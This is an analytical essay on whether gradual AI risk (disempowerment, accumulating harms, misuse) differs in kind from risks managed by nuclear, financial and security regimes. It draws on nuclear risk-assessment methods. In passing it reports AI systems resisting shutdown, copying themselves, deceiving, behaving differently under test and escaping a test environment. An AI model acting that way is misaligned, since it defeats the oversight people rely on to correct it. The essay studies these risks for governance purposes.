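# Does gradual AI risk differ in kind from other managed technological risks?

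## Gradual AI risk and the regimes it is compared with

Gradual AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe while advancing step by step, without a sudden jump in capability or a single decisive event. The best-known accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a machine that quickly becomes far more intelligent than people and takes control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included a slower possibility, the erosion of humanity's potential, in a list of existential risks in 2002, but researchers have worked out the gradual case in detail only in the past few years. Societies already manage the risks of nuclear reactors, medicines, banks and greenhouse gases, each through its own regime, meaning a set of rules, institutions and methods. Gradual AI risk may be manageable in the same way, as those who regard AI as a normal technology expect, or those methods may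 not work on it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also applies the term "frontier AI" to agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and robots built on these models. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adopts a definition under which a risk is catastrophic if it threatens widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A risk is existential if it threatens humanity's long-term potential.

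Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems that matter. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find definitions of this sort too narrow, because people care less about commanding machines than about getting what they want. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control gradually, and to AI far less capable than superintelligence. For example, a town that can switch off every AI system it uses, but can no longer run its hospital without them, has kept control in the narrow sense but lost much of it in the wider sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it, and accepts that gradual,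 systemic change could lead to this.

### What "gradual" means

"Gradual" describes how AI capabilities respond to increases in computing power, research effort and data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with these inputs, without large jumps. The supporting evidence is that large jumps are rare in the history of technology and that the ordinary scaling-up of AI has so far tended not to produce them on broad tests.

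The assumption restricts how capability changes with inputs, but not how fast it changes over time. If capability is C = f(I), where I stands for the inputs, then the growth of C per year is f′(I) multiplied by the growth of I per year, and continuity restricts only f. If AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, research effort could multiply within months, and capability would climb steeply while still rising smoothly with effort. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat such an acceleration as plausible before 2030, along with a slowdown and a continuation at current rates. Gradual progress can therefore be fast, so the absence of a jump helps little if a regulator needs five years to write a rule.

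The other half of the definition is the absence of a decisive event. A slow build-up can still release its harm in minutes, which the everyday sense of "gradual" does not suggest. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the leading American stock indices fell and recovered within half an hour, and the fall temporarily erased almost $1 trillion in market value. One large sell order had set off a cascade among high-frequency trading algorithms. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because the algorithms had spread through the market over years, with no leap in their abilities. It is a mild precedent, since prices recovered and nobody lost their life or autonomy.

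### Human influence lost by displacement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of a gradual catastrophe. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. A system that fails people badly enough therefore eventually fails too. This dependence is easy to overlook as a safeguard because every society so far has had it.

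In the economy, producers and workers depend on each other, because people spend what they earn by working and producers make what people will buy. American consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for more than a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers with few other jobs to take. Firms that keep close human oversight would lose business to firms that do not. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages in the early years would be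 poor evidence of safety.

The argument about culture draws on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a surviving ideology could be. AI systems that write, select and circulate material for people, and increasingly for one another, would allow more harmful ideologies to survive.

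States depend on their citizens to provide revenue, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law from day to day. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their populations. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. Automating the police and army would also remove the possibility that an officer refuses an order, which is a check even on dictators.

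One system can correct another, but this can shift the burden onto the system making the correction. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, household spending recovers, but citizens now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. The burden has moved to political institutions just as they too are becoming less dependent on the public. Meanwhile, companies can use their growing wealth to influence legislation and public opinion.

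Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could happen without any AI system plotting, even if each does exactly what its user asked and each firm, ministry and household follows its own sensible incentives. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become effectively irreversible, but that intervention is still possible.

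This argument about incentives has little direct evidence behind it so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of large language models, suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even when their work departs from human values. But the study calls the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it examines, so its findings cannot be taken as evidence of that larger process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which models a similar path of step-by-step delegation, cautions that dependence on AI does not necessarily produce disempowerment.

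The assumption most open to doubt is that the public would stay passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and almost no organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters have already struck over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform worldwide loss of influence. These are good reasons to doubt that the process would run smoothly or everywhere at once, but weaker reasons to doubt the mechanism itself. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, countries that held back would forgo the economic gains,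 and power would pass to the states whose populations had lost the most influence.

### Small harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a different argument that AI catastrophe could be gradual. She distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one misaligned superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The trigger matters less than the earlier weakening, because the same event would have done only temporary harm to a resilient society.

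Her main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, convincing fakes have polluted public debate so badly that people cannot agree on facts. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens. Surveillance has led citizens to censor themselves. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc. The scenario's numbers are illustrative, not forecasts.

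Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and the crash sets off riots. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official instructions, so attempts to restore order fail. Faults in AI systems that had been minor in calm conditions spread to hospitals and communications. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

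Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to trace how a disturbance starts, spreads through connections, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. The decisive case has one source whose effects reach everywhere at once, while the accumulative case has many sources, each affecting a cluster of institutions, and the damage comes from how the clusters interact.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began as a regional outbreak and disrupted supply chains everywhere. This supports the claim that shocks now travel quickly and far, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered from the pandemic. The step from a terrible collapse to an unrecoverable one remains the least secure part of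 the hypothesis. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this is a reason to build monitoring for them, though she acknowledges that the dynamic models this would require have yet to be developed.

The two accounts suggest that a regulator should watch for different things. In Kasirzadeh's account, society visibly deteriorates before it collapses. In the milder version of the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, output is growing, crime is down and public services work well, so the indicators that governments usually consult would look good.

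### Misuse and misalignment without a jump

Neither displacement nor accumulation exhausts gradual AI risk. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (among which they place loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy. All of these can grow by small steps. Each generation of models may give a would-be poisoner slightly better advice, or be slightly better at concealing what it is doing. Chin describes several catastrophic risks along a common set of dimensions and pairs each with a precedent from before modern AI:

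| Risk | Intent | Who or what acts | Path to harm | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons of mass harm | Intentional | People | Linear, single agent | Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 |
| Cyberattack | Intentional | People or AI | Linear, single agent | Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | AI | Linear, single agent | Military coup in Chile, 1973 |
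| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Variable | Non-linear, many agents | Flash Crash, 2010 |

The table's categories can overlap in practice. A deliberate cyberattack triggers the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, although Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional. Still, the table helps explain why comparing gradual AI risk with existing regimes gives no single answer. Displacement results from people and firms responding to incentives, without an adversary, and is most like financial instability and pollution. Misuse involves human attackers who study the defences against them, as in computer security. Misaligned systems may themselves work against the safeguards meant to contain them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points to experiments that look for early forms of this, including AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

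### What a risk regime does

Every regime has six tasks. It must identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and measure them by judging how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must set limits on what operators may do and inspect them for compliance. When something goes wrong, it must respond, and then learn by changing the rules in light of what happened. An aviation authority does all six when it certifies an aircraft, checks its maintenance, grounds the fleet after a crash and rewrites the standard once investigators have found the cause. Chin's phases of risk management (identification, analysis, evaluation, mitigation, monitoring and review) cover much the same work.

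Regimes differ in who does this work and how much they rely on numbers. Kasirzadeh, drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, distinguishes four models. The first is that of American agencies from the 1960s to the 1980s, which relied heavily on quantitative assessment and cost-benefit analysis. The second, found in United States environmental law, gave more room to public participation. In the third, a central regulator scores activities by risk and concentrates its enforcement on those with the highest scores. This model shaped the European Union's AI Act. In the fourth, companies manage their own risks under official guidance, such as the voluntary framework of the American standards agency NIST.

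For AI, the difficulties begin with the first task. In Chin's model of gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, which is also what customers want to buy. A regulator can hardly ban it at the source, so most of the work has to focus on how society adopts the technology. Kasirzadeh's proposals are similar. She would address decisive risk with central controls like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, and accumulative risk with a network of sectoral bodies that pool their data, much as financial regulators monitor risks building up across banks.

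Six existing cases show how such methods fare against different kinds of hazard. Formal risk analysis suits nuclear reactors well, since engineers can list the ways a plant might fail and a reactor does not change its behaviour in response to safeguards. Antimicrobial resistance arises because bacteria evolve in response to the drugs used against them. In finance, banks and traders rearrange their business around the rules. In computer security, attackers look for gaps in each new defence, and societies tolerate a steady flow of breaches. Climate policy deals with emissions that do damage as they accumulate and that may push parts of the Earth system past points of no return. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation to prevent a war that would be too destructive for any government to treat as a lesson for next time.

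## What would make a risk different in kind

A risk differs in kind from other risks if the methods used to manage them would not work on it. If those methods would work but be more expensive or less effective, the difference is only one of degree. If AI differs from reactors, medicines and banks only in degree, societies can extend their existing methods and spend more on them. People who call AI different in kind may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

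### Three readings of the claim

The novelty reading is that AI has a property no other managed risk has. Finding another hazard that has the same property and is already managed by some regime would refute this. Lists of what is special about AI often fail this test because they compare AI with only one other technology. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists traits that AI does not share with nuclear weapons: it has many uses, private companies lead its development, people can often obtain it freely, and it is becoming much cheaper. AI does differ from nuclear weapons in these ways, but electricity also has many uses, private companies develop most medicines, and anyone can download encryption software. The list also includes AI's ability to resemble human intelligence, which is harder to find in another technology. Klyman and Piliero conclude that no single analogy is complete,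 and recommend also looking at fields such as aviation, finance and outer space.

Novelty alone also doesn't make a risk different in kind. A new painkiller may contain a molecule no earlier drug contained, but ordinary clinical trials will still work on it.

On the precondition reading, AI removes something that an existing method needs. Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, need a line between peaceful and military activity. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. The United States can therefore help nearly 50 countries with nuclear energy on condition that they forgo those steps. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

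AI risk differs in kind, in this sense, when AI fails a precondition of a particular method for managing risk. Reactor regulation, for example, requires that engineers can list failures in advance. Because methods have different preconditions, AI could differ in kind for arms inspectors but only in degree for people who defend computer networks. To refute a claim that AI differs in kind, a critic must show that AI meets the precondition or that the method works without it.

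On the combination reading, each of AI's troublesome properties has a precedent, but no regime has faced them all together. A regime that has coped with all of them would refute this reading, as would evidence that the methods for each property work as well together as they do separately. Later sections apply all three readings to particular regimes and methods.

### Familiar traits in a new combination

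AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) identifies four traits of AI risk "not shared by any other single risk management field". It pairs each one with a field that already deals with it and a technique that AI developers could borrow:

| Trait of AI risk | Field with experience of it | Technique to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| It changes every few months | Finance | One person responsible for each type of risk, all meeting regularly as a committee |
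| It often involves an adversary | Computer security | Separate assessments of the attacker and of the defences |
| It takes many forms | Enterprise risk management, which covers all of a company's risks | Two independent audit teams, one internal and one external |
| The harm falls on society | Environmental risk assessment | Weighing several types of harm and evidence together |

The article concludes, optimistically, that AI has no exact precedent but developers can learn from each field in turn. That works only if the different fields' techniques are compatible, which the article does not examine. An assessment broad enough to cover health, the economy and the environment takes time, and a new model may appear before the assessors finish. A bank's risk committee can act quickly partly because its members are protecting their own employer from losses. An AI company's committee would have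 a weaker incentive to prevent harm to strangers.

A unique combination of traits proves little, because any technology is unique if the list of traits is long enough. Those who argue that the combination makes AI risk different in kind need to show that a method able to handle either of two traits alone fails when both are present. They also need to explain why computer security is not a counterexample. It has faced adversaries and rapid change for decades, across nearly every industry, and its failures often hurt bystanders.

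### How a difference in degree can become one in kind

A risk does not become different in kind just by getting larger. Suppose a regulator inspects chemical plants. If the number of plants doubles, the regulator can hire twice as many inspectors and inspect each plant as well as before. If the plants become ten times larger, an accident will do more damage and the regulator may demand thicker walls, but inspection still works.

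Faster change has a different effect, first weakening inspection and eventually making it useless. If an inspection takes T months and a plant is redesigned every L months, each design runs uninspected for its first T months. The plant therefore spends a fraction 1 − T/L of its life under a valid inspection, or none of it if L is no longer than T. When inspections take six months, a plant redesigned every five years is covered 90% of the time. Coverage falls to 50% with yearly redesigns, 25% with redesigns every eight months, and zero with redesigns every six months or more often. At that point, extra inspectors help only if they can make each inspection shorter.

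The regulator could restore coverage to 100% by forbidding companies to run a new design until the inspection is complete, but every improvement would then arrive six months late. So crossing the threshold makes inspection after launch ineffective, although approval before launch still works if regulators accept the delay.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known opponents of the view that AI is exceptional. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, uses the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. The essay classes AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

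Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that new capabilities take a long time to affect society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce the thesis to the claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. Competition may tempt companies to neglect safety, as it did in meatpacking, mining and steamboats, but regulation stopped this in those industries by making companies bear the costs.

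Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misalignment, arguing that an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. This argument is less reassuring about a system that behaves well only during testing. They acknowledge that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that better detection can address.

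They also concede that regulation could fail if adoption became so fast that regulators could not intervene in time, which is another form of the inspection threshold. In 2025 they had seen no such case in consequential work. They cited a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by forecasters who expect very rapid progress, replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and argues that this use had mostly bypassed institutions. Hours of use are a reasonable guide to economic impact, but the doctors' use matters more to a safety regulator because a two-minute consultation can change a patient's treatment. Even so, asking an AI system for advice is still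 far from handing it the decision.

Both sides expect AI's role in its own development to increase without a sudden jump, though the AI Futures Project expects this to produce very steep growth. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. That exception does not cover steep but continuous growth, which could still take AI past a regulator's threshold. The 2025 guide made the stronger claim that the framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system.

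Observers disagree about whether such an acceleration has begun. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on research at the AI company Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration there, but it relied on an internal Anthropic measure and on data that outsiders cannot check. The writer Ramez Naam sees no sign of any acceleration.

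### Misuse and the exchange with Thompson

The argument from slow adoption does not extend to misuse, because a criminal can start using a new tool the day it becomes available, even though a hospital may need years to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and their argument about misuse instead depends on the balance between attack and defence and on society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand harm and adapt.

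The journalist Derek Thompson finds Kapoor and Narayanan more persuasive on economics than on danger. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that American growth is average, that unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable. But he stresses that if AI came to improve itself, its powers could change in a way that those of earlier technologies did not. Cars changed the world, he writes, but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his central argument as the claim that AI is abnormal because it develops emergent capabilities, which no one designed and which even its developers do not know about in advance.

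They answer this claim of novelty with a precedent. Programs that search software for security flaws, such as by feeding it many unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years. Anyone, including attackers, could download these programs, yet they became standard tools of defence. The authors admit that the internet's early years were rougher, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

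The precedent of flaw-finding programs shows that society can absorb a superhuman ability to find flaws. It is a weaker answer to the argument from emergence, because these programs do what their makers built them to do, and defenders knew what they were preparing for. Medicines are a closer match because some side effects appear only after a drug goes on sale. Regulators respond by monitoring patients and withdrawing drugs. These cases suggest that undiscovered properties are not unique to AI, but one standard remedy may fail because a regulator cannot withdraw an AI model once people have downloaded it.

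Narayanan and Kapoor also stress in their guide that unpredictability is normal, since nobody foresaw all the effects of cars or social media. They mean effects on society, whereas Thompson is concerned with what the technology itself can do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider technical progress easier to predict than social effects, and cite a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo that was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about how it would affect society. But a regulator may not be able to tell from a forecast of general progress which dangerous skill will appear in the next model.

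### What comparisons with nuclear weapons can establish

Nuclear technology is the precedent that writers on AI governance use most, especially for catastrophic risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent. They cover early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works regularly acknowledge large differences between the two technologies. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, private companies dominate AI, and governments have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

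Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful without a close similarity between the two technologies. It supplies concepts such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", which adapts nuclear deterrence to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. It also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. An AI treaty that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Finally, equally radical proposals for AI are easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed placing atomic technology under international control.

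Pointing out that AI is unlike a bomb therefore does not refute everyone who makes the comparison. The comparison's popularity also does not show that nuclear methods would work on AI. Hatz's review covers works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so it is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of how often it misleads. Works on copying nuclear methods directly reach mixed conclusions. Most analyses of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency stress how poorly the model fits, while those on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting reactor regulation.

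### From "different in kind" to extraordinary measures

Thompson suggests that if AI is abnormal, the government must adopt extraordinary regulations, such as barring companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By these criteria, even a routine measure can be partly extraordinary, since drug regulators act on anticipated harm when they keep medicines off the market until trials have shown them to be safe.

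If a risk differs in kind, it follows only that some established method fails. Justifying an extraordinary measure also requires showing that no less restrictive method would do, that the measure would work, and that its benefits would justify the loss of liberty. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that determined rivals can match the leading models within months. If so, the lack of a bottleneck that makes AI different in kind for arms controllers is also a reason not to copy arms control. Klyman and Piliero see advanced chips as a partial bottleneck that could limit who trains the most capable models, but not who uses a model after its release.

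Governments have also misjudged which technologies need extraordinary measures. The United States restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into all private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Courts and the executive later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. It is also unsafe to assume that a "normal" technology will need no extraordinary measures. Dynamite was an industrial product with many legitimate uses, but bombings with it helped drive the growth of federal surveillance.

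Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction on AI companies. They think evaluating models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Their preferred policy of resilience depends on legislatures and agencies funding and coordinating the work in time, and they describe the American government's record on this as underwhelming.

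## Reactor safety: listing failures in advance

Nuclear regulators routinely act on harm before it happens. An energy company needs a licence to build, run or dismantle a reactor, and it must show that the plant is safe. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that a national agency decides how much risk is acceptable and the operator has to prove that its plant stays within the limit. American regulators state part of the limit as a number. British regulators expect operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further improvement would far outweigh the benefit. Both approaches require engineers to work out in advance how the plant could fail.

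### How engineers list failures

Licensing starts from design-basis accidents, a fixed set of accidents that a plant must withstand without a dangerous release of radiation. Typical examples are a break in the largest cooling pipe, the loss of power from the grid, and the strongest earthquake that geologists expect at the site. For each one, the applicant calculates temperatures and pressures using pessimistic assumptions, and must normally show that the plant would cope even if one safety component also failed. For decades, accidents worse than these received much less attention.

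Since any safeguard can fail, engineers also use defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of the term from the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls for several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on one alone. In most reactors, ceramic fuel pellets hold in most of the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes contain the pellets, a steel vessel contains the tubes and their cooling water, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. Backup pumps and generators protect these barriers, and evacuation plans limit the harm if the barriers fail.

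Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) adds probabilities to the list. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a disturbance such as a power cut and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. To find the chance that a safeguard fails, they draw a fault tree, tracing the failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If the safeguard fails only when two parts both fail, engineers multiply the probabilities of the two failures, provided the failures are independent. If either failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small. The total for all sequences that end in damaged fuel is the core damage frequency.

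The method had problems at first. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 General Electric assessment that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year. The company had reasoned that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied the probabilities. The NRC sponsored a much more thorough study in 1975, but within a few years declared the study's overall risk figures unreliable. The method stayed in use because it was useful for comparing designs and finding weak points. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke et al., 2016), the NRC formally adopted a policy of promoting PRA in 1995, but it never bases a decision on PRA results alone.

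### Two generators and a power cut

A reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water. Suppose that a plant has two diesel generators in case the grid fails, and that losing all power for too long damages the fuel. The figures below are illustrative.

| Step in the accident | Probability | Frequency up to this step, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 0.05 per year | 5 in 100 |
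| The first generator fails | 0.01 | 5 in 10,000 |
| The second generator fails | 0.01 | 5 in 1 million |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.1 | 5 in 10 million |

The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of one generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as contaminated fuel from a shared tank. The chance that both fail is then 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.0006, up from 0.0001. The accident frequency rises roughly sixfold, to about 3 in a million per year.

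This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards that engineers had assumed were independent. Adding more of the same equipment does little to prevent it. A third generator would make the accident 100 times rarer if failures were independent, but only about 15% less frequent if the shared cause disables all three. A generator of another design, with its own fuel and on higher ground, would help more.

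Ee and colleagues describe a near-disaster of this sort from 1961, when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's break-up made two more useless, so a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid. The running reactors shut down automatically and the backup generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled 12 of its 13 generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 of the 13 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The surviving generator, which was air-cooled, supplied the two newest reactors and their fuel stayed intact, but the fuel in three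 other reactors melted.

Critics complained that PRA had not predicted this accident. Siu and colleagues record that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought these critics misunderstood what such models are. He had a point, because an analysis can show that a plant depends too heavily on its generators without identifying the wave that will flood them. But an accident sequence that analysts leave out adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it is. In 2008 the plant's owner estimated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but it did not raise the plant's defences before the accident.

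### What the industry learned from three accidents

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although the containment building held in nearly all the radioactive material. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

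The NRC responded by requiring clearer control rooms, better training and emergency plans for the surrounding area. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates reports of near-misses and sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. The companies had a strong reason to police each other, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. They also knew the NRC could close a plant.

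In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a test with several safety systems switched off. The reactor's power tended to rise when its cooling water turned to steam, and the tips of its control rods briefly raised the power further as the rods went in, so pressing the shutdown button made matters worse. The reactor exploded, and because it had no full containment building, radioactive material spread across Europe. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type, and governments agreed conventions on early warning and nuclear safety. In 1989, the world's nuclear operators founded an association to extend peer inspection across borders.

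After Fukushima, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one. American regulators ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready, and the industry stocked two national depots with spare equipment. The American changes reduced the reliance on lists of possible failures, because a portable pump can help whatever caused the power cut.

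The accident record suggests that reactors became safer, but it contains few accidents. Raju counts eight commercial reactors with significant fuel melting in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. Five of these accidents happened before 1990. About 430 reactors ran worldwide from 1990 on, for a total of roughly 10,000 reactor-years. The rate therefore fell from about one accident per 1,000 reactor-years to one per 3,300, or one per 10,000 if the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as a single event. Even if the underlying rate had stayed constant, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least five of the eight accidents fell in the earlier period.

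Sudden automatic shutdowns provide more data. American reactors averaged several a year around 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. The decline is good evidence that maintenance and operation improved, but a plant whose sea wall is too low can still run smoothly for decades.

### Testing the preconditions on frontier models

Reactor regulation works as well as it does because several conditions hold. Failure has a physical definition, scientists understand the physics, and engineers can list most of the ways a plant could fail. The plant stays as the regulator licensed it, barriers contain the radioactive material at one site, and operators can shut the reactor down.

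Core damage means that fuel has overheated and begun to break up, which inspectors can confirm. Some AI failures are nearly as clear-cut, such as a model reaching the internet from a test environment that should have blocked it. Others are harder to define. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss an influential proposal that counts an AI failure as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it can do harm on that scale, and who should decide. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without any AI system malfunctioning, so it has no equivalent of core damage.

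Engineers can calculate how fast uncooled fuel heats up because the same physical laws apply in every reactor. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a model will do from its design and training, which is why emergent abilities can surprise them. Their lists of failures are therefore incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from these failures and then restored limited access. The nuclear industry also extended its lists after accidents, but this took years and the accidents did far more harm.

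AI developers have an advantage over reactor engineers, who can't repeat whole-plant accidents to measure how often they happen or how often the containment holds. Developers can measure a model's failure rate because they can copy it, save versions of it during training, and run the same task thousands of times with small variations. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks of that kind. At a million tasks a day, however, even that rate would allow up to 1,000 failures daily. The inference also breaks down if real tasks differ from the tests, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. And because copies of a model share its weaknesses, a flaw that makes one copy fail can also affect the copy checking it, just as one flood can disable two generators in the same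 basement.

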